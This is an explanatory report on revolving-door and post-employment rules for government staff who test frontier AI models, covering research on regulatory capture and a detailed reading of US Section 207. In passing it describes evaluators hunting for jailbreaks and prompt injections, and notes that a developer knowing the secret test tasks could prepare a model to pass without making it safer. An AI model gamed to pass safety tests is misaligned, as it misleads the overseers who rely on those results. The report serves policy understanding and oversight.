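# Retention and post-employment restrictions for government AI safety staff

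## What are post-employment restrictions, and who tests frontier AI for governments?

A post-employment restriction is a rule that limits what a person may do for a new employer after leaving public service. Legislators wrote most such rules with regulators, procurement officers and senior officials in mind. In the last few years the rules have also come to cover evaluators, a new group of public employees who test frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. Evaluators work at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), at a US Commerce Department centre known for most of 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and at the European Commission's AI Office. All three bodies are small. The companies whose systems they test can pay far more and have an obvious use for someone who knows how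 governments test.

The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between public bodies and the companies those bodies oversee, test or buy from. *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* (2019), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the first US federal provision on it to 1872. In 1919 Congress barred former procurement officials from being paid to help press claims under contracts that had been open during their time in office. A 1944 statute barred former officials for two years from pursuing claims connected with their old duties, and in 1962 Congress enacted parts of what is now Section 207 (18 U.S.C. § 207), the main criminal statute on what former federal employees may do. Legislators were mostly thinking of former officials who come back to ask the government for something, which an evaluator who joins an AI company may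 never do.

### The harms, and the cost of preventing them

The rules are meant to prevent four harms. One is that an official may favour a future employer while still in office. An evaluator who hopes for a job offer from an AI company might spend two days instead of ten looking for a way round its safeguards, or word a bad result gently, perhaps without noticing. Researchers disagree about how much harm the revolving door does. The Congressional Research Service cites two studies which concluded that the prospect of private jobs led regulators to support the industry they regulated, and others that found benefits in the ties between regulators and firms.

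Once she has left, she can use her contacts with former colleagues to get her new employer a hearing that a rival without such a recruit would not get. She may also bring her new employer confidential information belonging to the government or another company. Even if everybody behaved well, the public may stop trusting the tests. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs made this point in a 1977 report on a bill to amend the federal rules, saying that appearances often matter as much as the truth where public integrity is concerned.

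The same committee warned that the policy "can be pressed too far" and that overly strict rules damage the government's ability to attract and keep able people. Part of a job's value to a candidate is the jobs it leads to, so a rule that closes some of those off makes the public post less attractive, especially to candidates with the best outside options. A machine-learning researcher who spends a year away from frontier work loses a year of high wages and, because the field moves quickly, some of her skill. Rules strict enough to prevent every conflict of interest could therefore leave a government with no competent applicants. The committee treated the deterrent effect as beyond doubt, but it is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

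### The kinds of rule

Suppose an evaluator has spent two years testing models from several companies, and one of them, Company A, starts talking to her about a job. She recuses herself at once, handing Company A's next test to a colleague. Recusal means stepping back from a decision because of a personal interest in it, such as a job offer. She may also have to tell her managers about the talks or, under a stricter rule, get approval before she accepts. The British government's Business Appointment Rules work this second way, and approval can come with conditions.

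If she takes the job, a waiting period would keep her from starting it, whatever the work, for a set time after her last day in government, such as six months. A contact ban is milder because it lets her start at Company A the following Monday, but for a year she may not call or write to her old colleagues to influence them on its behalf. A contact ban alone would still let her explain to Company A's staff how the government thinks.

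A ban on switching sides is narrower but often lasts longer. If she led the government's test of a model and Company A later disputes the result, she may not argue Company A's case in that dispute, although she may speak for it about a model she never worked on. Under federal law, this ban lasts for life if the employee took part in the matter personally and substantially. The last restriction is the duty of confidence, which forbids her to tell Company A what she learned about Company B's unreleased model. This duty applies even if she never contacts her old office, and it would still apply if she went to a university.

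These tools cover the four harms unevenly. Recusal protects the tests a tester would have run during job talks, but not those she ran in the months before, when she may only have been hoping for an offer. Contact bans and bans on switching sides deal with influence. Only the duty of confidence deals directly with what she knows, though a waiting period helps by letting that knowledge go out of date before she can use it. American federal law focuses more on influence than on knowledge. The Congressional Research Service observes that the statutes concentrate on "representational" activity, which means speaking to the government for somebody else.

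The available data also focus on lobbying. Working with graduate students at Texas A&M University, the Service counted the Cabinet department officials under Presidents George W. Bush and Obama who had registered as lobbyists before or after their service. About 92% had never registered. The Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI, had the highest share of lobbyists, at 18%. The count would not show that an engineer had left the department to build products for a company if the engineer never registered to lobby.

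### The bodies that do the testing

AISI has the most money of the three testing operations whose budgets are easy to compare. It is legally a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to the AI Security Institute's home page, so all its staff are civil servants. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, gave it the mission of minimising surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. In February 2025, DSIT changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name, in what it described as a reset (DSIT, 2025).

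By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff in addition to its policy and operations teams, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the revolving door also brings in knowledge that a government would struggle to develop itself. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of its existing budget.

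AISI has no legal power to fine a company, order changes to a model or delay a release. It sees models before the public does because companies agree to show them, and it says its privileged view of how companies develop their systems comes from working closely with them.

CAISI depends on the same goodwill but has far less money. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and works within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older abbreviation is still more familiar. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the wider change that the new name is part of. President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 directing agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

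The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking since August why its public reports on AI systems had ceased. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Anonymous accounts call for some caution, but this one is consistent with an earlier report. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a story by the news site The Information, which cited a White House official on a plan to move three senior people from the centre. Critics fear that officials might soften findings to please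 the technology industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and funds. Such moves could also affect evaluators' post-employment restrictions, because the office a person formally belongs to can determine which former colleagues a contact ban covers.

Companies take part in CAISI's tests voluntarily. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* notes that CAISI also works with OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that the administration had not published it.

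The AI Office differs from the other bodies in that it can compel companies to act. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks and use these powers where talks fall short.

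The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests concerned the safety and security of models, including independent external evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

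The AI Office has few people for these tasks. A Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that it employed 145 staff in six teams at the end of July, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would bring those two teams to 110 people but depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

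Many of the newcomers will not be permanent officials. In a July 2026 job call for the AI Office, the European Commission (2026) offered one-year contracts that can be extended to a total of six years. Staff hired on these terms have to think about their next employer from the start.

### What an evaluator does, and what she comes to know

The list of work that CAISI published in December 2025 gives a rough picture of what its evaluators do. Someone on a cyber team might spend two days writing test tasks, such as a practice network with a hidden flaw that the model must find and exploit. She would then run the model on the tasks many times, sometimes by itself and sometimes with a human expert using it, since what a model can do for a skilled attacker may differ from what it can do alone. A colleague on the biology side would do the same with problems in molecular prediction and design.

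The tester then reads through each step of the run, because the final score can mislead. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even though the agent made a serious mistake along the way, which only someone who reads every step will see. The tester also has to check whether the marking is reliable, if another AI model did it, and whether the gap between two models is larger than chance would produce.

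She spends part of the week attacking safeguards. She looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads while it works. Safeguards also hinder measurement, because she can learn little from a refusal about what the model could have done, so developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Some of the work may take place in classified settings. By Friday she is writing up results for officials or going over them with the developer.

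After a year or two of this work, she knows things that are worth money to other people. She knows what unreleased models can do, and so roughly how far ahead or behind each company is, months before its competitors find out. That knowledge loses most of its value when the models are released. Her knowledge of safeguards can stay valuable for longer, because an attack that worked on one company's model may work on another's. Until someone fixes the weakness, the attack is dangerous if malicious people learn of it, and embarrassing to the developer.

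Her knowledge of test methods belongs to the government. AISI publishes many of its tools, including a testing framework named Inspect, so its general approach is public. The particular tasks, and the kinds of failure that the evaluators tend to miss, are not public. A company that knew them could prepare a model to do well on the test without making the model safer.

If any of this leaked and a company lost trust in the three bodies, the AI Office could still demand access, but AISI and CAISI could not. A developer that feared its evaluator would soon work for a rival would have good reason to show AISI or CAISI less, or to stop sending them models.

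## Does the prospect of a company job change how officials judge companies?

An evaluator who hopes to join an AI company has a reason to please it while she still works for the government. She may do that by going easy on its models if the company wants sympathetic officials. But if it wants to hire people who can find dangerous flaws before the public does, she can best impress it with a record of hard and clever tests, perhaps including tests of its own models. Economists have developed theories of both incentives and tested them on patent examiners, government lawyers, bank regulators and credit rating analysts.

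### The capture account and the schooling account

According to the regulatory capture account, officials go easy on firms that may hire them, even without an explicit bargain. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, point out that an official may simply avoid annoying someone she will soon ask for a favour.

On the schooling account, officials expect employers to pay for expertise, so they become stricter or more skilled to show their worth. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to two theoretical papers from 1995. In Che's model, an official who expects firms to want her technical skill acquires that skill in office, which makes her a better regulator. In Salant's model, she enforces aggressively to signal her competence. But *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking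 Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) notes that officials might also favour needlessly complex rules, because they can later sell their knowledge of them.

The capture hypothesis predicts that an official will treat her future employer better than other firms, especially while that employer is hiring. The schooling hypothesis predicts that officials who later leave will be stricter or more accurate than colleagues who stay, especially when the new job uses what they learned in the old one. Both can be true of the same official, who may be strict with nearly every firm but lenient with one. Much of the apparent conflict in the research arises because researchers who compare officials with one another tend to find schooling, while those who compare one official's treatment of different firms tend to find capture.

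### Officials who leave, compared with those who stay

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American financial markets, and its lawyers often leave for private law firms. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers went on to private law firms. The researchers judged how tough enforcement was by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

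The lawyers who left for law firms had enforcement records much like the others', except that they won larger damages in cases where the SEC collected any. The difference was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. An increase from about the median to the 75th percentile on the researchers' measure of that specialisation was associated with 28% higher damages. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and the SEC was 7.4% more likely to charge the chief executive, though this last result fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. There were also some signs of capture, as enforcement was weaker on a few outcomes among lawyers based in Washington who joined specialist firms, and among those who joined specialist firms with many former SEC staff.

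Ability could explain the main result, since good lawyers may both win tough outcomes and attract good offers, whatever motivates them. deHaan and colleagues reply that the toughness appeared mainly among lawyers bound for specialist firms, and that it remained after controlling for law school and experience. They add that the distinction need not matter for policy, because the departing lawyers were tougher either way. That seems only partly right, because a ban on such jobs would reduce lawyers' effort if the hope of a job makes them work harder, but would mainly change who applies if the result comes from ability.

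The evidence from the SEC is limited in two ways. First, the SEC does not release data on companies that it investigated but never charged, so a lawyer who did a company a favour by dropping a case would not appear in the sample. Second, a lawyer who is hard on an accused company is not being hard on the law firm that later hires her. She may even be creating business for the firm, a motive close to the "market expansion" theory that Zheng puts forward in *The revolving door*. Cox and Thomas judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive in *Revolving Elites* (2019).

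Lucca and colleagues gathered 34,064 career profiles of current and former bank regulators from a professional networking site. They compared people's moves with the number of severe enforcement orders that each agency issued in each state and year. Slightly more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was heavy, whereas fewer should have left if they were getting jobs by being lenient. Enforcement was more strongly linked to moves into regulation, which rose by about 12% of a standard deviation when enforcement rose by one standard deviation. These results fit the idea that people join agencies to learn the rules and leave when that knowledge is worth most.

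It also fits a simpler explanation in which local banks get into trouble, agencies hire more staff to deal with them, and banks need help with the new orders from anybody who understands them. The researchers controlled for national economic conditions, but they measured the strictness of agencies, not individuals, so a bank could have hired the most lenient person in a strict office without changing the result. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve" and say it cannot rule out distortions at a finer level.

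Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied 994 publicly traded financial firms, 31% of which had at least one director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. When a firm announced such a hire, its shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. Investors evidently valued these hires, but the price rise alone doesn't show whether they valued expertise or influence.

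Other results fit better with the view that firms hire former regulators for their expertise. Shive and Forster found that a firm's risk fell in the quarter after the hire and that its risk management increased, especially when the recruit came from an agency that monitors the safety of financial firms. They found little sign that regulators brought fewer public enforcement actions against the firm or imposed smaller fines around that time. However, a firm that had already decided to become more cautious might hire a former regulator as part of that change, and public actions don't include matters that supervisors settle in private.

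A more recent study of senior federal regulators, by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, had a similar result. Regulators who move between government and industry issue more enforcement actions than those who do not, but they also oversee more rules, and more complex ones. Some of the extra enforcement may therefore come from their having bigger jobs.

### One official, different firms

Patent examination allows a more direct test, because each examiner decides on applications from many law firms and may later join one of them. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about 1.02 million American patent applications, decided mostly between 2001 and 2015, to the examiners who handled them and to the law firms that hired examiners. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical specialism, so an examiner can't easily pick the good ones from a favoured firm.

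Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. This held when the researchers compared the same examiner's decisions across firms and accounted for some firms winning more patents from all examiners. Examiners also granted more patents to firms that might have hired them but did not. In the most demanding comparison, the grant rate was 5.0 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal area as the eventual employer, and 8.45 points higher for the employer itself.

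An examiner might of course approve of a firm's work and apply there for that reason, or the firm might recruit examiners who already agreed with it. Tabakovic and Wollmann have several answers to this:

- In years of weak private-sector job growth the extra leniency averaged 7.4 percentage points, and in strong years 16. Sympathy alone should not double when the job market improves.
- Examiners who left tended to find work near where they had studied, and while in office they had granted more patents to firms near there. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern.
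- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers went on to receive 21% to 27% fewer citations in later patents, a common if rough measure of quality. If the examiners had merely happened to see good applications from those firms, one would expect the opposite.

Examiners can also be lenient about how much a patent covers. On average, examination adds about 65 words that narrow the shortest independent claim in an application. It added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words when the applicant's law firm later hired the examiner. A favour of that size would be hard to detect in any single application.

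This evidence does not completely rule out that firms chose people who already favored them, but together it makes capture the most likely explanation. Yet the examiners who later left also look better than their colleagues when judged by citations, since the patents they granted received roughly 6% to 9% more overall. The researchers hesitate to read much into a difference between groups of people, but it is consistent with able examiners making better decisions in general and worse ones where a job was at stake.

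Credit rating agencies are private companies, but their analysts have a similar conflict of interest, because they rate debt issued by firms, or arranged by banks, that may later hire them. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared analysts' ratings of their future employers with benchmark ratings, and found that analysts inflated these ratings before they moved but did not inflate those of other firms they covered. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly 10% of a standard deviation, which is modest. According to deHaan and colleagues, an earlier version of the 2016 study found that these analysts tended to rate toughly except in their last year before leaving.

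Market measures of the firms' credit quality indicated that the analysts' ratings became less informative. The ratings should have become more informative if the analysts had rated these firms highly, and wanted to work at them, because they knew something good about the firms that outsiders did not.

Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found both effects among 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's. She linked the analysts to 24,406 ratings of securitised debt (bundles of loans repackaged as bonds) that Moody's issued between 2000 and 2009, and measured their accuracy by the corrections that a separate Moody's team later made. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than average was 78% (5.5 percentage points) more likely to get a job at a prestigious bank that arranged such deals.

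Talented analysts may be both more accurate and more employable, so Kempf followed the same analysts as their chances of a bank job changed for reasons outside their control, such as a jump in banks' demand for staff. When the likelihood of a move rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%. This is the best evidence in these studies that the prospect of an outside job can make people work harder in their current one.

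Optimism about a bank's deals raised an analyst's chance of a job at that bank, but optimism in general did not help her get hired. The bank may have been returning a favour or recruiting someone who honestly shared its view of the deals. The result was the same for investors who relied on the rating. Kempf concludes that a broad ban on bank jobs would probably reduce analysts' effort more than a ban limited to banks whose deals they had recently rated.

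### What carries over to the testing of AI models

None of these studies covers AI evaluators, and no published study appears to measure bias among them. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), in which Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao summarise their own research on leniency, describes the evidence as thin even for federal regulators in general. Any conclusion about evaluators has to come from comparing their decisions with those of the people in these studies.

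An evaluator can favour a company even though she grants no licences and, at the AI Office, somebody else imposes any fine her results lead to. She helps choose which dangers to test for and which tasks to use. She decides how hard to push the model, including how many days to spend and how many attempts to allow. When a run is ambiguous, she decides whether the model succeeded or the test was faulty. She also words the findings and has some influence over who sees them and what the public learns.

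The schooling account fits attempts to break a model quite well. An evaluator at AISI or CAISI who wants a job in industry has good reason to be good at this work, because finding a new way round a safeguard takes skills that AI companies need. The company whose model she breaks may even be grateful for the chance to fix the weakness before release.

An evaluator's managers can see when she gets a model to perform a dangerous task, but if the model fails after two days of attempts, they cannot easily tell whether it lacks the ability or would have succeeded on the tenth day. She could work hard on four companies' models and stop a little early on the fifth company's. In that case, schooling may explain how hard she works in general, while capture may explain how she divides her effort between companies.

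The choice of tests is harder to judge, because it resembles the SEC's decision not to bring a case, which deHaan and colleagues could not observe. If an evaluator leaves out a test on which Company A's model might do badly, there is no result for anyone to question. Schooling could also distort this choice, because inventive new tests impress employers more than repeated routine checks, even when the government needs the routine checks. This is a milder form of the problem that Lucca and colleagues raised about complex rules.

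Capture better explains how evaluators settle ambiguous runs and word their findings. These are small judgements about a company whose name the evaluator knows, much like the words a patent examiner adds to a claim or the grade an analyst gives a bond. An evaluator shows little skill by writing that a model gives an attacker "substantial" rather than "limited" help, and the harsher word may annoy a future boss. The patent and rating studies suggest a slight tilt toward the company in such cases, not a false report.

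The two accounts have different implications for publication. A good paper on test methods shows prospective employers the evaluator's skill, so she should want to publish it, but she may not want to publish an embarrassing result about a prospective employer's model. However, a single evaluator rarely decides what is published, and at AISI or CAISI even a manager who never intends to leave may soften a report to keep the agency's voluntary access to unreleased models. A study that found mild reports could therefore easily attribute them to the revolving door when the actual cause was the agency's dependence on the companies' goodwill.

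Other differences make it uncertain whether the older findings apply to AI evaluators. SEC lawyers mostly join law firms rather than the companies they prosecute, so being tough does little harm to their job prospects. An AI evaluator may join the company whose model she tested, which makes her more like the analysts in the study by Cornaggia and colleagues and should make capture more likely. On the other hand, capture may be less likely than among patent examiners, who decide largely alone and whose supervisors mostly approve their work unread. Several people may work on an AI evaluation and see the same runs, so an evaluator who wanted to shade a result would have to get it past them.

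There are also very few frontier AI companies. Patent examiners extended some of their leniency to firms that might have hired them, and for an AI evaluator those firms could include every company she tests. If she were slightly lenient with all of them, comparing her treatment of different companies would not reveal it.

The same difficulty arises if evaluators share AI companies' outlook. Another ProMarket article raises the possibility of "cultural capture" at the SEC, where a shared outlook has the effect that critics usually attribute to the hope of a job. None of the enforcement lawyers identified in the article as working there in 2015 left for traditional litigation on behalf of shareholders. Several of AISI's leaders came from AI companies, and many evaluators will have friends who work at one. Someone with that background might find a company's explanation reasonable without wanting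 anything from the company, and a rule about her next job would not change her mind.

The methods that worked for patents would be difficult to apply to AI evaluations. They required a very large number of decisions, assigned nearly at random to named individuals, and some later indication of which decisions were right. CAISI's 40-odd evaluations by May 2026 are far too few to detect a difference of eight or ten percentage points. An agency could learn more by having a second team, with no prospect of a job at the company, repeat a sample of tests without seeing the first team's results.

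## What may a former United States evaluator do for an AI company?

Federal law imposes no general waiting period, so a CAISI evaluator who finishes testing a company's unreleased model on Friday may start work at that company on Monday. Section 207 limits what she may say to the government on the company's behalf, but she may do research for the company, build its products and advise it privately on how to deal with CAISI.

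That result is surprising, given why Congress passed such laws. Maskell (2010) writes in *Post-Employment, "Revolving Door," Laws for Federal Personnel* that one of their earliest aims was to stop former employees from using the government's confidential information against it for a private client. In 1973, a federal appeals court relied on that aim when it upheld the ban on switching sides. But Congress protected the information only indirectly, by forbidding former employees to speak to the government for the client, so a former evaluator can still use what she knows if she doesn't contact anyone in government.

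### The lifetime ban on switching sides

The broadest restriction covers every employee of the executive branch, whatever her rank or pay. Under the statute, which OpenJurist's *18 USC 207* reproduces, a former employee commits an offence if she:

- knowingly communicates with, or appears before, a federal agency, court or official;
- intends to influence them by doing so;
- acts on behalf of someone other than herself or the United States; and
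- does so about a particular matter involving specific parties that she worked on personally and substantially while in government, and in which the United States has a stake, either as a party or because its interest is direct and substantial.

The ban lasts as long as the matter does. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees executive branch ethics rules, explains the terms in 5 C.F.R. Part 2641, with dozens of examples. CustomsMobile's *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States* reprints the sections on the lifetime and two-year bans.

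A communication can be a call, an email or a question, if the former employee intends the government to know that it comes from her. An appearance requires only her presence. In one example, a company under investigation by the workplace safety regulator hires a former regional head of that regulator, brings her to a meeting with the regulator and introduces her as its compliance adviser. She has made a prohibited appearance even though she says nothing.

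A former evaluator intends to influence the government if she wants a discretionary decision from it or addresses a point that is or may be in dispute. She may ask for the date of a hearing but may not ask an old colleague to move it forward. Even sending purely factual information can count as an attempt to influence. For example, a former medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) attempts to influence the agency when he sends it trial data on his new employer's drug, because the company wants approval. A former evaluator who sent CAISI her new employer's own safety results, hoping it would soften a finding, would be in much the same position.

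Most evaluators will have taken part "personally and substantially" in the tests they ran. A small role counts if it concerns the merits of the matter, and a single critical step can be enough. Scheduling meetings or reviewing budgets doesn't count. In one of the examples, a programmer wrote general software for analysing complaints and entered the data on a trade complaint for a colleague, but she didn't take part substantially in that complaint. By analogy, the person who designs attacks on Company A's model is covered, while an engineer who maintains the testing software for every team probably isn't.

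### Whether a model test is a "particular matter involving specific parties"

A particular matter can be an investigation, an application, a contract or even the making of a rule. The lifetime ban applies only if the matter also involves specific parties. Such a matter is typically a proceeding that affects the legal rights of identified parties, or a distinct transaction or related set of transactions between them.

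CAISI's testing agreement with Company A clearly fits this definition because it is between two known parties. Whether a single test fits is less clear, because CAISI cannot grant or refuse a licence and the result changes nobody's legal rights. But the test is still a distinct set of dealings between the government and a named company about a named model.

The rules that CustomsMobile reprints include a close parallel, in which a company consults a regulator before applying for approval of a product. The company provides data on the product's composition and safety, and the regulator advises it on what further studies to run. An official who did much of the work on that advice may not later represent the company when it applies, even though there was no formal application at the time. A company that shows CAISI an unreleased model and discusses its weaknesses is doing something similar,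 so an evaluator should assume that the test counts. The argument for counting the test is weaker if CAISI tests a publicly available model without the developer's help, because CAISI and the developer have had no dealings. Even then, a test aimed at one company's product looks rather like an investigation of that company.

Work that applies to all developers falls outside the ban. In another example, an FDA employee drafts a rule for a type of medical device that only three or four companies make or are developing. The rule is still general because other manufacturers could enter the market. She may therefore later represent one of those companies on the rule. The frontier AI industry is about as concentrated, so an evaluator who wrote CAISI's guidelines for testing biological risks could join a frontier company and argue for changes to those guidelines the next week.

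The hardest question in applying Section 207 to evaluators is whether the next model is the same matter as the previous one, and none of the examples in these rules involves an AI model. The rules call for weighing all the relevant factors, including whether the two matters involve the same facts, parties, issues and confidential information, and how much time has passed. Separate agreements are usually separate matters, unless one was contemplated in the other. An extension or amendment is usually part of the original matter, unless it makes fundamental changes.

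Two examples about military supplies and one about satellites show how this might work:

- The Army buys four million mortar shells and later adds another million to the same specification. That is the same matter. If the extra shells have new design features and the maker must also find new ways to deliver them, the Army may treat the order as a new matter.
- A Navy engineer oversees the clean-up of an oil spill in Maine under a broad contract. After he joins the contractor, the Navy orders the removal of lead paint in Connecticut under the same contract. The Navy could treat this as a separate matter, because the work, the place and the time all differ and he had no role in the contract as a whole.
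- An agency hires a company to install nearly identical satellite systems at twenty field offices under one contract. The agency should not split the installations into separate matters.

Suppose one agreement covers all the models Company A will release over several years. An evaluator who negotiated or oversaw that agreement would take a risk by representing Company A on any test under it. An evaluator who worked on only one test is more like the Navy engineer. But if CAISI runs much the same tests on each model, they look more like the satellite installations, and the rules allow an agency to divide a contract only in compelling circumstances. The weaknesses she found may also persist in the next model, and then both tests involve the same confidential information.

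A minor update two months later is probably the same matter, while a new generation of model that CAISI tests under a new agreement is probably a different one. Cases between these two are less clear. The law firm Covington warns that ethics officials in different agencies may read the restrictions differently, so a departing evaluator would do well to ask her own agency's ethics office about the specific models she expects to work on.

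### Longer lists of forbidden contacts for managers

The two-year ban works like the lifetime ban but covers matters that were pending under the employee's official responsibility in her last year, even if she never worked on them. It affects supervisors, because an employee without staff has no official responsibility, in this sense, even for her own assignments. The head of a CAISI testing team has it for every test her team runs, including those she steps back from. If she recused herself from Company A's test because she was discussing a job there, and her deputy ran it, she still couldn't represent Company A on that test for two years after leaving.

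The one-year contact ban is wider, because it doesn't depend on what the person worked on. For a year after leaving a senior post, she may not contact her former department or agency on anyone else's behalf to seek official action on any matter, including one that arose after she left. The ban applies to people above the senior-employee threshold, which is 86.5% of the basic pay for Level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026), from the federal government's personnel office, puts Level II at $228,000, so the threshold for 2026 is:

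0.865 × $228,000 = $197,220

Only basic pay counts towards this figure. Locality pay, the supplement for working in an expensive area, does not.

In December 2025 CAISI advertised for a research scientist to evaluate AI systems in Washington or San Francisco. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a salary range of $120,579 to $195,200. The range almost certainly includes locality pay, although the notice does not specify this. The top figure was the 2025 rate for Level IV of the Executive Schedule, which caps most federal salaries after locality pay is added. If so, the scientist's basic pay would be tens of thousands of dollars below the threshold. Even if the whole $195,200 were basic pay, it would be $2,020 below the 2026 threshold and $31 below the $195,231 that Covington gives for 2025.

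The one-year ban therefore doesn't apply to evaluators on these terms. A routine pay rise is unlikely to change that, since Level IV is $197,200 in 2026, $20 below the threshold. Federal salaries also tend to cluster below the threshold, possibly in part because of the ban.

The ban can reach CAISI's managers and perhaps a few senior scientists. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-ES* (2026) gives a pay range for senior executives of $151,661 to $228,000 in agencies with a certified appraisal system, and up to $209,600 in others. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) gives the same range for senior scientific posts. Pay in either group could therefore fall above or below the ban's threshold. The Commerce Department could ask OGE to waive the ban for such posts. OGE would have to find that the ban caused undue hardship in recruiting and that a waiver would not create a potential for undue influence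 or unfair advantage.

The lobbying limits on senior CAISI staff who move to the White House depend on whether they go on loan or transfer permanently. The text in OpenJurist treats a person on loan as an employee of both agencies during the loan. A senior official on loan to the White House who then left government could not lobby either office for a year. If she transferred permanently and left government more than a year later, the one-year ban would no longer stop her from lobbying her old colleagues at Commerce, though the lifetime ban would still apply to tests she had worked on. A separate two-year contact ban applies to the Vice President, cabinet secretaries and the best-paid White House staff.

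For one year after leaving, senior employees also may not represent foreign governments or foreign political parties before any federal agency, or advise them in private on how to influence an agency. A senior CAISI manager could join AISI and test models there at once, but for a year she could not help the British government win a decision from an American agency. An evaluator below the threshold could give that help. The limit doesn't cover foreign companies as such, so either of them could join a privately owned AI developer abroad without breaking it.

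Another one-year ban applies at any level of pay, but only to people who worked on trade or treaty negotiations and had access to protected information about them. They may not use that information to advise anyone on the negotiations. Few evaluators will be in that position unless governments begin to negotiate a treaty on AI testing and ask them for technical advice.

### An evaluator who joins Company A and then Company B

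Suppose an evaluator led the technical work on CAISI's test of Company A's model, A-1. She managed no staff and earned $150,000 in basic pay. CAISI concluded that A-1's safeguards were weak, and Company A disputes this. She recused herself when the company approached her about a job, and she now works there. On her first day, Section 207 allows her to:

- do research on new models, strengthen A-1's safeguards and run the company's own tests;
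- explain to her new colleagues how CAISI works, and draft the arguments they will put to it about A-1;
- contact CAISI for Company A about a separate matter that she did not work on;
- ask CAISI a routine question, such as whether it has finished its report on A-1;
- lobby members of Congress and their staff, even about A-1, since the lifetime ban does not cover contacts with them; and
- defend A-1 in a newspaper article, or at a large conference that the government does not sponsor and that many people from outside government attend.

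A former evaluator may draft arguments for the company, and the rules in CustomsMobile include an almost identical example. A government employee administers a research contract with a company and then goes to work there. A vice president asks her for a paper on whom to approach at her old agency and what to say to them, so that the company can win more funding and settle a dispute in its favour. Section 207 allows her to write the paper and does not limit its contents, but other duties may, particularly those under trade secret laws.

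She may not call a former colleague to argue that CAISI misjudged A-1, or raise the subject with her old boss at a party. She may not sit prominently on Company A's side of the table when the two organisations discuss the result. If a dispute about A-1 arises at a routine technical meeting she is attending, she has to stay out of it and may have to leave the room. The company may use her draft, but if it sends CAISI a document that she expects CAISI to recognise as hers, that counts as a communication from her even if she didn't sign it.

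The lifetime and two-year bans have an exception for former employees who communicate scientific or technological information under an agency's procedures or a special certification. This could matter a great deal to evaluators, because CAISI might want the person who best understands A-1's safeguards to explain them, and she may now work for Company A. Without the exception, she could answer purely factual questions only where there was no real dispute and the company was not seeking a decision.

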